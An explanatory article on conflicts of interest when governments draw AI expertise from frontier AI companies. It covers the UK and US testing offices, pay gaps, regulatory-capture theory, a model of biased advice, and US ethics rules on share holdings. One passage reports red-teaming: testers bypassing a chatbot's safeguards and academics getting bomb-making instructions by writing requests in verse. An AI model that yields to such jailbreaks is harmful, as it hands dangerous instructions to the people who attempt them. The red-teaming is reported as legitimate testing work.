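# Conflicts of interest when AI regulators draw expertise from frontier AI companies

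## Why AI regulators rely on people from the companies

Governments have started to test and regulate the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they need people who understand how the models work. Most of these people work for the companies that develop the models, known as frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many of the rest used to work for one of these companies, own shares in one, or do research funded by one. When they advise a government on rules for the industry or take a job in the office that writes the rules, they often have a conflict of interest, because money or the prospect of a future job could distort judgments they should make in the public's interest.

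A ministry may have to decide whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer's staff know the model best, but they profit from its release. Engineers at a rival company know similar models but may profit from a delay, and former employees of either company may still hold shares or hope to return. A professor with no stake in the decision has probably never trained a model of that size. Even if all of these people are honest, the ministry can't check much of what they tell it without asking someone else from the same small group.

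### The government bodies that test models

Britain and the United States each run an office that examines frontier models. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which began as a task force in 2023. In May of that year, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and got each to promise British officials access to new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Six months later, Sunak turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, as The New York Times reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and its staff had found major safety gaps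 in every leading model they had tested.

The American office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and it had no permanent director in November 2026.

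Neither office is a regulator in the strict sense. AISI has no regulatory power, and CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. They matter here because the two governments employ people there who can examine frontier models in depth, and because ministers and legislators can use their findings when deciding whether to intervene.

### How much of the expertise sits in companies

The usual figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by the Stanford University institute HAI. Its data on models come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a list of notable ones. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 92%. Companies and universities together made another five, and universities alone made one. OpenAI made the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. Epoch's staff choose the models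 by hand, for technical advances, historical significance or citations, so the list does not cover every model. But companies also carried out the largest training runs on the list, which suggests that a stricter cut-off would hardly favour universities.

Access to computing power explains much of why regulators rely on people from the companies. Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the big cloud companies' data centres account for much of that growth. Training a large model depends partly on knowing what goes wrong at that scale, and researchers without the chips have few ways to learn it.

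Outsiders also cannot learn the subject simply by reading what is public. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and only four with fully open-source code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (a measure of a model's size), the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a commentary from Fudan University. Developers also withhold some models from the public, at least at first. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and kept it from general release, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to it.

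New AI PhDs also tend to go into industry, but less than talk of a "brain drain" suggests. According to figures that Stanford HAI took from a survey of university departments, 63% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to companies in 2024, 32% to academia and 2% (nine people) to government. Among graduates who took a job in one of these sectors, industry's share fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, and all of the growth in the number of graduates taking these jobs was in academia. The supply of trained researchers outside the companies is therefore growing, but new PhDs usually lack experience of a frontier training run, which a university can't provide.

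### The pay gap

The New York Times reported that AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The size of the pay gap depends on the period those packages covered, which the newspaper did not give. A package of $2 million a year would be about ten times the AISI maximum, while $2 million in shares earned over four years would be $500,000 a year, or about two and a half times the maximum.

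AISI's pay is good by British public-sector standards. Its 2026 advertisement for a *Research Engineer* lists most offers at between £65,000 and £145,000, plus an employer pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £96,000 to £115,000 in October 2026 for a *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*. AISI had to go well beyond the ordinary civil service scale to offer this much. For one grade, it advertised a package of £85,000 to £95,000 on a base salary of £42,495, so at least half of the package is a special allowance for technical skill.

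The pay gap also affects who joins. Some take the cut because they care about the work. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before moving in April 2024. Irving's reasons, given in *Why I joined AISI*, were that safety research was progressing too slowly and that senior technical people were especially rare in work close to policy. Others can afford the cut because a company has already made them rich, and they may still hold its shares. Others treat government as a temporary "tour of duty", as some at AISI call it, and will need an employer afterwards. Low pay therefore probably not only keeps company people away but also makes conflicts of interest more common among those who do come.

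### Which knowledge is scarce outside the companies

"AI expertise" covers several things, and governments depend on the companies for some of them far more than for others.

Knowledge of how to build a frontier model is the scarcest kind of expertise, for the reasons above, and it probably also goes out of date. If methods change as quickly as computing power grows, an engineer who left a company two years ago may describe methods its staff no longer use, and a government that wants current knowledge has to keep hiring.

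Testing a finished model, however, is a skill that people can evidently learn in a university or a government office. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old computer scientist who studied at Harvard and chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco, heads the institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. His team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Academics in Italy got bomb-making instructions out of a model by writing their requests in verse.

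Testers depend on the companies for access to their models. AISI at first asked for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and its developer's most valuable asset. The companies refused, so officials settled for testing through a chat interface on the companies' servers, with a promise that the companies would not log the tests. Irving told TIME that, given how little access AISI had, only the companies could run some of the experiments needed to rule out dangers with more confidence. Even this limited access is voluntary, and a company can withdraw it. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, for the first time, as Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), Kelly relayed reports from later that month that AISI would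 not get to test new models from either company. This time the reason was political, as the White House wanted an American review first, according to Stan in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

Only insiders know what goes on inside a particular company, such as how long its staff tested a model, what they found, and whether a manager overruled them. AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train the top models. But this knowledge is information more than skill. A civil servant would need several years' practice to become skilled at training models, whereas a government could get the information without hiring anyone, by passing a law that requires companies to hand over their records.

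The companies have no such advantage in law, public administration or the social effects of AI, or in the specialist subjects behind the most serious risks. Universities, hospitals and intelligence agencies have experts on pathogens or computer intrusion. AISI draws some of its staff from intelligence agencies, and Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A government can't cite a shortage of outside experts to justify filling a panel on AI and employment with company engineers.

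### What counts as a conflict of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where doctors' ties to drug companies raised the issue decades ago. Thompson (1993), in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, distinguished a primary interest from a secondary one. Professional duty determines the primary interest, which includes the patient's health for a doctor and would be the public's safety and welfare for an official who assesses AI models. The secondary interest is whatever else the person stands to gain. It is usually legitimate, as a doctor's pay is, and may even be a desirable part of the job. Thompson added that rules concentrate on money because it is more objective than other motives, not because it is worse.

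In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment or actions regarding a primary one. By this definition, whether someone has a conflict is settled before they give any advice. An adviser who owns shares in an AI company has a conflict whether they argue for a light rule or a strict one, and they may be right in either case. An ethics officer can check an adviser's shareholdings much more easily than their motives.

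Ethics codes commonly sort conflicts of interest into actual, potential and perceived ones. An official who owns AI shares and is drafting AI rules has an actual conflict. If the same official works on farm subsidies, the conflict is only potential, but it would become actual if they moved to the AI team. A perceived conflict is one that outsiders could reasonably suspect, whether or not it exists. For example, people may distrust an official's advice on AI because they remember the official owning AI shares, even if the official sold them all before starting the job. The line between actual and potential conflicts is not firm. If a risk is enough to make a conflict, an official who is likely to move to the AI team next month arguably already has an actual one.

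Three neighbouring ideas need keeping apart from it.

- Bias is a judgment that really does lean. It can come from an interest, but also from training, temperament or the company one keeps, and people with a conflict can be free of it.
- Corruption is the abuse of a public office for private gain, such as taking money for a decision. It is something a person does, where a conflict is a position a person is in.
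- Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation towards the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. It describes a regulator's conduct as a whole, and it can come about with no conflicted official anywhere, for instance because everything the officials know comes from the industry.

Treating every link as disqualifying has its own drawbacks. According to an account by Harvard's Ash Center, Archon Fung and Dennis Thompson gave the example of an economist of education who was barred from work on federal student loans because she had a student loan herself, like tens of millions of other Americans. They argued that overzealous rules can keep capable people out of public service and discredit reasonable rules. In AI, a ban on everyone with a past or present tie to a frontier company could do serious harm because it would exclude most of the people who have ever built a frontier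 model.

### The interests, and the roles in which they matter

Financial interests are the easiest to list: salary, consulting fees, research grants, and above all equity (shares, or rights to future shares, that employees usually earn over several years). Career interests are vaguer. An official who hopes to work at a company, or return to one, has reason to stay on good terms with it even without a job offer.

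People take on an organisation's institutional interests when they join it. After the quarrel over model weights, British officials concluded that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them, because AISI's work depended on their goodwill. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this is hard to avoid when access is voluntary. A career civil servant with no shares and no plans to leave feels that pressure as much as a former OpenAI researcher does. CAISSI's duties create a similar pressure. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, while also testing that industry's products for danger.

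Intellectual interests are the most disputed. A researcher who has argued for ten years that AI could cause a catastrophe, or that such warnings are hype, has a reputation that depends on being right. It is unclear whether this should count as a conflict, because experts tend to have a record of firm views. Few qualified people would be free of conflicts if it did, but leaving it out would mean treating a small shareholding as more serious than a position someone has defended for a whole career.

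How much any of these interests matters depends on what the person is there to do. People with links to AI companies serve governments in at least six roles:

- An official is on the public payroll and may draft rules or decide. The ties that matter are mostly those left over from the last job and those in prospect with the next.
- A secondee works in government for a time but keeps a job, a salary or a right of return at the sending organisation. AISI's job advertisements mention secondment as one way in.
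- An adviser has a minister's ear, often part-time, and may hold other posts as well. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, became both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September 2026, in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).
- A panel member helps to write a report or a standard alongside others and normally keeps an outside job throughout.
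- An outside tester examines models under contract or by agreement, and may depend on the developer for access, for fees, or for both.
- A witness gives evidence to a legislature or a court. A company's witness appears under the company's name, so listeners can at least allow for the interest. They have a harder time with a witness who appears as an independent professor and has a grant from the same company.

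## How an expert's interest changes the advice

An engineer who owns shares in an AI company can give a ministry bad advice without lying or taking a bribe. Social scientists have described several ways an interest can affect an expert's advice, and in some of them the expert believes the advice is right. The differences matter because a rule that prevents secret deals does not prevent honest mistakes.

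### Exchange of favours

The best-known theory of industry influence on regulation comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry can supply the votes and money a political party needs. In return it may get subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Voters who each lose only a few dollars have little reason to find out about it.

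Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. The limits were stricter where railway hauls were short, since trucks competed best over short distances, and looser where many farmers owned trucks. Together with road quality, these factors explained about half of the variation between states' limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

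*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews later economic research that looked more closely at the regulator, including models of a legislature, a regulator and a firm. In these models, the regulator learns something that the legislature can't see, such as the firm's true costs. The firm will pay the regulator to keep quiet, up to the amount it would lose if the regulator reported the information. The legislature can respond by rewarding the regulator for reporting or by giving it less discretion. In an AI testing office, the hidden fact might be a dangerous capability that a tester has found.

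De Chiara and Schwarz, in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show that a firm may prefer to offer an official the prospect of a well-paid job rather than a bribe. Serving officials can see whom the firm hires and learn that it rewards friendly ones. An industry norm can then replace any explicit agreement, so an investigator would find no deal to prosecute. Researchers have tested in several industries whether officials respond to such prospects, with mixed results.

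Stigler's general claim has not held up well. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of a 2013 book on capture, Moss and Carpenter concluded that fully captured regulators are probably rare, if they exist at all. They warned against inferring capture from who benefits. For instance, the US Federal Radio Commission protected existing stations in 1927 when it refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and historians long cited the decision as a classic case of capture. But listeners and radio manufacturers had supported it too, and two of the book's contributors found essentially no evidence of capture.

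Moss and Carpenter also thought that companies now press for weaker rules more often than for rules that keep rivals out. An AI developer may want either fewer tests for its own models or costly tests that a smaller competitor can't afford.

Whether to regulate at all depends partly on the amount of capture. The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and gives this as one reason to leave AI mostly to general law and the courts. Moss and Carpenter offer a simple way to weigh that argument. Suppose a rule brings benefits B at a cost K, and industry influence takes away a further C. If B − K − C is still above the minimum that makes a rule worthwhile, the public is better off with the distorted rule than with none. They call capture "strong" only when C is large enough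 to make having no rule the better choice, which they suspect is uncommon. This calculation doesn't address Dickinson's other objections to AI-specific law, such as how little legislators can know about a fast-moving technology.

### Control over the facts

A regulator with no interest of its own can still make bad decisions if an interested party controls what it sees. A company can do this by withholding information or by sending more than the regulator's staff can digest. The law professor Wendy Wagner called the second method "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) and blamed the American rules of procedure. Congress and the courts never required participants to filter what they submit, so participants do better by sending too much than too little. In a 2011 version of the article, she added that rules intended to keep decisions open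 had made many decisions obscure to all but the best-informed insiders.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in AI policy. They collected 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten US federal agencies, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. If companies were exploiting an information advantage, one might expect their comments to contain the most evidence.

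Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This is evidence against the version of the theory in which companies win by citing more sources than everyone else. It is weaker evidence against Wagner's version, which concerns sheer volume, because the comparison holds length constant and excludes attached reports. Counting citations also misses what a company withheld or told an official in a private meeting. Withheld information and private meetings may matter more in frontier AI, since outsiders know so little about how companies train and test their models.

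### Shared identity and status

Officials may also adopt an industry's views because they like or admire the people who hold them. The legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013). He proposed that regulators are more likely to accept a position from people they see as part of their own group, people in their social circle, or people of higher social or intellectual standing. According to ProMarket, he argued that in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks won over federal agencies partly by convincing them that deregulation served the public.

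In this account, the official may have no interest at stake. An adviser who owns shares in a company can pass on the company's worldview to colleagues who own none, and they then defend it sincerely. An ethics office that checks each person's holdings would find the adviser's conflict but miss its effect on the rest of the team.

Kwak himself conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that the theory is hard to test, because regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and nobody keeps data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. An official who agrees with a company's engineers may have been swayed by their prestige or by a good argument.

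### Sincere but self-serving judgment

The best experimental evidence is about people who misjudge in their own favour while trying to be accurate. In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with colleagues, gave pairs of students the same papers from a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a car driver. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, and earned a small bonus if the guess was within $5,000 of the award. On average, the motorcyclists guessed $14,527 more than the drivers, and the two groups' ideas of a fair settlement were $17,709 apart.

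In a second experiment, some students learned which side they were on only after reading the papers. The gap between the two sides' guesses was $6,936 in this group, compared with $18,555 among students who knew their side from the start, and 6% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 28%. The interest therefore seems to bias people more while they take in the evidence than when they later state a view. If the same holds for AI experts, an engineer who sells all her shares when she joins a ministry may keep conclusions she formed while she owned them.

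Warning people about the bias did not help. Students who read a description of it expected their opponents to be biased, but the two sides' guesses were no closer than before. Asking students to list the weaknesses of their own case cut the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%.

Babcock and Loewenstein found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They asked the heads of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania to name districts comparable to their own. Average salaries were about 2.4% higher in the districts the unions listed than in those the boards listed. Both sides could use true figures and still get different averages, because each chose which districts to compare. An AI expert can similarly choose whether to compare a new model with a search engine or with a weapon.

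These experiments show that a bias can be sincere, but they don't measure how large it would be in an AI ministry. The students had an assigned opponent and half an hour to bargain, whereas an official has a duty to the public and colleagues who can object. But the students had only a few dollars at stake, and an engineer's shares may be worth millions.

### What people in AI policy report

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with people who work on AI policy about which of these routes they see in use. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. One was with a group, so more than 17 people took part. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics or researchers, and the other ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation,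 four of them European. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of channels of influence and asked which mattered most at the time.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems, measures and rules policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, speak at hearings | 13 |
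| Academic capture | Influence academics, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from deference to technical skill or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours to politicians and their staff | 4 |
| Information overload | Send more than officials can assess | 1 |
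| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of rule-makers or standards bodies | 1 |

The interviewees worried far more about companies withholding information than about companies sending too much. They disagreed on whether the revolving door was a serious problem yet. None thought regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak described for banking, although several had seen politicians defer to well-known executives. One interviewee said that executives dismiss outside experts as old and out of date, and present "the builders" as the only people who understand the technology.

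A former congressional staffer said companies can influence policy advice without changing anyone's mind. They can support academics whose sincere views already suit them, with invitations to advisory boards or endowed professorships. Policymakers then hear more from these academics than from others. Checking any one expert for bias would not reveal this, because each is giving an honest view.

Most interviewees feared industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

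The counts measure how many interviewees found a channel important, not how often companies use it or how much effect it has. Wei and colleagues chose their sample partly by convenience and referral, and it includes no one who could give the companies' side. They define agenda-setting so broadly, as almost any attempt to frame an issue, that it would probably have ranked near the top in any industry. The interviews took place before any of the governments concerned was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

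Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warned against reading their results as evidence of capture. By contrast, AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* describes the large AI companies as already controlling the narrative. Neither work can establish how much worse a regulator's decisions become when the adviser has an interest in the outcome.

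### A model of biased advice

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a paper in economic theory, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed how an expert who knows the facts advises a decision-maker who doesn't, when the two want slightly different things and the decision-maker can't check what the expert says.

Suppose a regulator must choose how lax a rule should be, on a scale from 0 (strictest) to 1 (laxest). The right level is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The expert knows the right level but wants the rule to be laxer than that by an amount b, and the regulator knows b. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the chosen rule and the one it wants.

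The regulator can't rely on the expert to report the right number. If the regulator believed the report, the expert would add b to it, and if the regulator subtracted b to correct for this, the expert would add more. The regulator can believe only vaguer statements, such as "the rule should be fairly strict", and responds to each by choosing the middle of the range it covers.

The ranges have to satisfy one condition. Where two of them meet, the expert must be indifferent between the two statements, or she would shade her answer towards the one she preferred. At a boundary a she wants a + b, so a + b must lie halfway between the regulator's two possible choices. Working this through, each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ranges and the lowest has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, and this must equal 1. L has to be positive, so N ranges are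 possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two ranges and 1.2 for three, so the expert can send at most two credible messages. The lower range has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The expert says "strict" if the right level is below 0.3 and "lax" if it is above, and the regulator chooses 0.15 or 0.65. At the boundary, the expert wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both of the regulator's choices.

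The average squared error measures how much the advice helps. A regulator with no advice chooses 0.5 and has an average squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. With the expert's two messages, the error falls to 0.031. If the regulator lets the expert decide, every rule is too lax by 0.1, but the error is only 0.010. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein drew attention to this comparison between delegating a decision and taking advice. In this example, the regulator does better by delegating whenever the expert can say anything credible.

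| Expert's bias b | Credible messages | Error when the regulator listens | Error when the expert decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Relying on a biased insider can therefore be rational if the bias is small and known. A regulator who lets the expert decide does better than one who consults nobody, up to a bias of about 0.29. Few governments would formally let a company's engineer write the rule, but they come close when they turn a company's existing safety practices into law.

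The example also shows why a lean towards industry is a poor measure of harm. Every rule leans towards the industry when the expert decides, yet the public is better off than when the regulator listens to the expert and discounts the advice. The regulator's rules are right on average, but they fit each case so badly that the public loses more.

### Where the model fails

The calculation assumes that the size of the bias is known. Suppose instead that the expert is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.4. The error when the expert decides is then 0.080, hardly better than with no advice. This is twice the 0.040 that the table gives for the average bias of 0.2, because squaring gives large misses more weight.

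The direction of an expert's bias matters too, especially when she is sincere. A sincere expert doesn't inflate her report in anticipation of a discount, so a regulator who knows that she leans lax by 0.1 can make the rule 0.1 stricter than she advises and get the right answer. But if the regulator assumes this and she actually leans strict by 0.1, perhaps because her old employer would gain from rules that burden its rivals, the same correction makes the rule 0.2 too strict. The squared error is then 0.04, four times what it would have been if the regulator had simply followed her advice.

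Under squared error, a rule that is too lax also counts as no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount, which is hard to accept for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. With b = 0.1, letting the expert decide is better than ignoring her and picking a strict rule only if an error on the lax side is less than about 23 times as bad as an equal error on the strict side. People who expect catastrophe from AI would put the ratio higher, and people who think the danger is exaggerated would put it far lower, so the two groups can disagree about using company experts even if they agree on how biased the experts are.

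A real regulator also makes more than one decision. If a company's expert persuades a ministry to drop a reporting requirement, the ministry will know less next year and depend on the company more. Repeated contact gives the expert a reason to protect her reputation, but Sobel showed in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) that an adviser with hostile aims may tell the truth on small matters to be believed on a large one.

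Finally, a ministry can usually choose among several experts with different interests. *A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, studies the case of two experts. If both lean the same way, the decision-maker gains nothing by consulting the second. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and a debate in which they can reply to each other can bring out the whole truth. Engineers from two rival AI companies may well lean in opposite directions on whether one company's model is safe to release. But they probably lean the same way on whether the whole industry should face stricter testing, and the ministry would need to find its second expert elsewhere.

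## Company shares held by government experts and advisers

Shares are the easiest of an adviser's interests to value, and US ethics law covers them in great detail. They matter more in AI than in most industries because frontier AI companies pay their technical staff heavily in equity, and people who leave for a government job can often keep the equity they have earned.

### How AI companies pay in shares

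Employees of these companies typically earn their equity in instalments over four years, and if they leave, they lose whatever has not yet vested. Some grants are options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set in advance. Others are restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of shares once the employee has earned them. For years OpenAI instead gave its staff "profit participation units", a claim on future profits that could gain value much as shares do.

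Such a holding can be worth millions on paper but hard to sell. Shares in an unlisted company have no open market, and a holder generally needs the company's consent to sell to a private buyer. Holders usually sell through a tender offer, in which the company brings in investors to buy shares from staff at a set price and decides who may sell and how much. Reuters reported that current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta can sell more easily because shares in Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta trade on the stock market.

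Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Within a week they had fallen below the offer price, according to Thomas Terrats in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to another Fortune article, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

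A hypothetical engineer leaves Anthropic with 20,000 vested shares and becomes a government adviser on AI. Her shares were worth $1.66 million at the offer price and about $2.41 million on 4 December. The gain of roughly $750,000 is nearly four times AISI's top ordinary salary of $195,000. The government might then ask her about a testing rule that would lower the company's value by 2%, which would cost her about $48,000, or a quarter of that salary.

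Her incentive comes from the part of her wealth that her advice can change. Here that part is $48,000, or a quarter of a year's pay, which is a lot to depend on one memo. Ordinary movement in the share price had just made her 15 times as much in two weeks, but that doesn't reduce the incentive, because she can't influence the stock market.

The 2% is only an illustration, and a rule that hurt smaller rivals more could even raise the value of her shares. The effect also depends on her former employer. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so a rule on frontier models would probably affect its shares less than Anthropic's. A former DeepMind engineer with $2.41 million in Alphabet shares would therefore likely have less at stake.

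### What US law forbids

In the United States, an official who advises on a matter that affects their own shares may be committing a crime. Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code forbids executive branch officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" if they know that it would directly and predictably affect their finances. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, from the U.S. Government Publishing Office, includes "the rendering of advice" in taking part, so the law covers advisers who make no decisions. It also applies to special government employees, who are temporary officials serving at most 130 days in a year, often while keeping another job. It does not apply to members of Congress, their staff or outside witnesses.

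Prosecutors rarely use the statute, the U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009). TRAC, a research group that tracks federal enforcement, had counted two prosecutions under it in fiscal year 2026 by August. The statute probably has most of its effect through what ethics officers tell people to sell before they start work.

Much depends on what counts as a particular matter, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) defines as a matter focused on specific persons or on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". A regulation for meat-packing companies qualifies, but a change to health and safety rules for every employer in the country does not. A bill to reform health care as a whole is also too broad, but work on its section capping drug prices is a particular matter because that section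 targets drug companies.

By the same reasoning, a testing rule for developers of frontier models should count as a particular matter, because it affects a handful of easily identified companies, while a rule for all employers that use AI should not. A national AI strategy is harder to classify. It probably starts out as broad policy and becomes a particular matter when its drafters turn to what developers must do. An adviser who holds shares could therefore lawfully attend the early meetings but have to withdraw from later ones.

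The other conditions are easier to meet than they sound. An effect is "predictable" if there is a real possibility that it will happen, however small the dollar amount. *Conflicts of Interest Considerations*, the Office of Government Ethics' guide to conflicts from assets, adds that any effect on the company's financial interests is enough, even if the share price doesn't change. Nobody has to show that a testing rule would lower Anthropic's value by, say, 2%.

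A companion guide on corporate employment, also in the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* series, covers kinds of pay that AI companies use, including stock options and restricted stock units (RSUs). According to the guide, options and RSUs create a potential conflict from the day the employee receives them, even if they have not vested. If the employee forfeits them on leaving the company, that potential conflict ends.

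The financial interests of a spouse or minor child count as the official's own. A spouse's equity gives the official an interest in anything that affects the spouse's employer, but a salary alone does not. An official married to an OpenAI engineer is therefore likely to have a disqualifying interest in any particular matter that affects OpenAI, even if the official has never worked in the industry.

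### Small holdings

The Office of Government Ethics, which interprets these rules for the whole executive branch, exempts interests it considers too small or remote to influence an official. In 2002, it raised the basic limit from $5,000 to $15,000 (*67 FR 12443*), and a June 2026 copy of the Code of Federal Regulations still has that figure. The limit varies with the kind of matter and applies to the combined holdings of the official, their spouse and their minor children. The right-hand column converts each limit into Anthropic shares at their 4 December price of about $120.

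| Matter | Example in AI | Limit | Anthropic shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company is a party | A contract with Anthropic | $15,000 in all affected companies | 124 |
| The company is affected but not a party | An investigation of a close rival | $25,000 in all affected companies | 207 |
| A general rule for a class of companies | A testing rule for frontier developers | $25,000 in any one company, $50,000 in all | 207 |
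| Any matter, through a fund specialising in the sector | A technology fund | $50,000 in funds of that sector | – |
| Any matter, through a diversified fund | A broad index fund | None | – |

The second row matters for AI because the field has so few companies. One example in the regulation is an adviser on a new lung cancer drug who owns $20,000 of stock in the maker of the only similar drug. Approval would hurt that company, so the adviser has a financial interest, but the holding is small enough to be exempt. An expert with a large holding in one AI developer may likewise have a financial interest in how the government treats another, at least when the two companies' models compete closely.

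A holding that was exempt when bought can also rise in value past the exemption limit. An official who bought 180 Anthropic shares at the offer price would have owned $14,940 worth, just under the $15,000 limit. By 4 December the same shares were worth about $21,700. Once the official knows that the holding has passed the limit, they have to stay out of the matter, sell the excess or ask for a waiver.

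These exemptions for shares cover only securities that a company has registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission and listed on an American exchange, so they don't apply to an unlisted company, however small the holding. This is probably because, without a market price, an ethics officer can't tell whether a holding is worth $14,000 or $40,000, and its owner can't easily sell the part above the limit. Until 19 November 2026, an official with a single Anthropic share therefore had a disqualifying interest, while a colleague with $15,000 of Alphabet shares was exempt.

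Another exemption lets a special government employee on a federal advisory committee work on general standards that affect their outside employer, as long as the employer is affected only as one of a class. In the regulation's example, a chemist from a drug company helps to write standards for vaccine trials while the employer is developing a vaccine. The exemption does not cover stock in the employer, so a chemist paid only a salary can use it, but it mostly doesn't help AI experts, who are usually paid in both salary and equity. An AI engineer with equity would need a waiver, or a holding small enough to fall under the limits above.

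### Selling, and permission to keep

An official with a larger holding can stay out of matters that affect it, sell the shares, or get a waiver. Staying out works for someone whose job rarely involves AI companies, but it would leave a tester at CAISI with little to do, because any rule for frontier developers affects all of them, including the one whose shares the tester owns.

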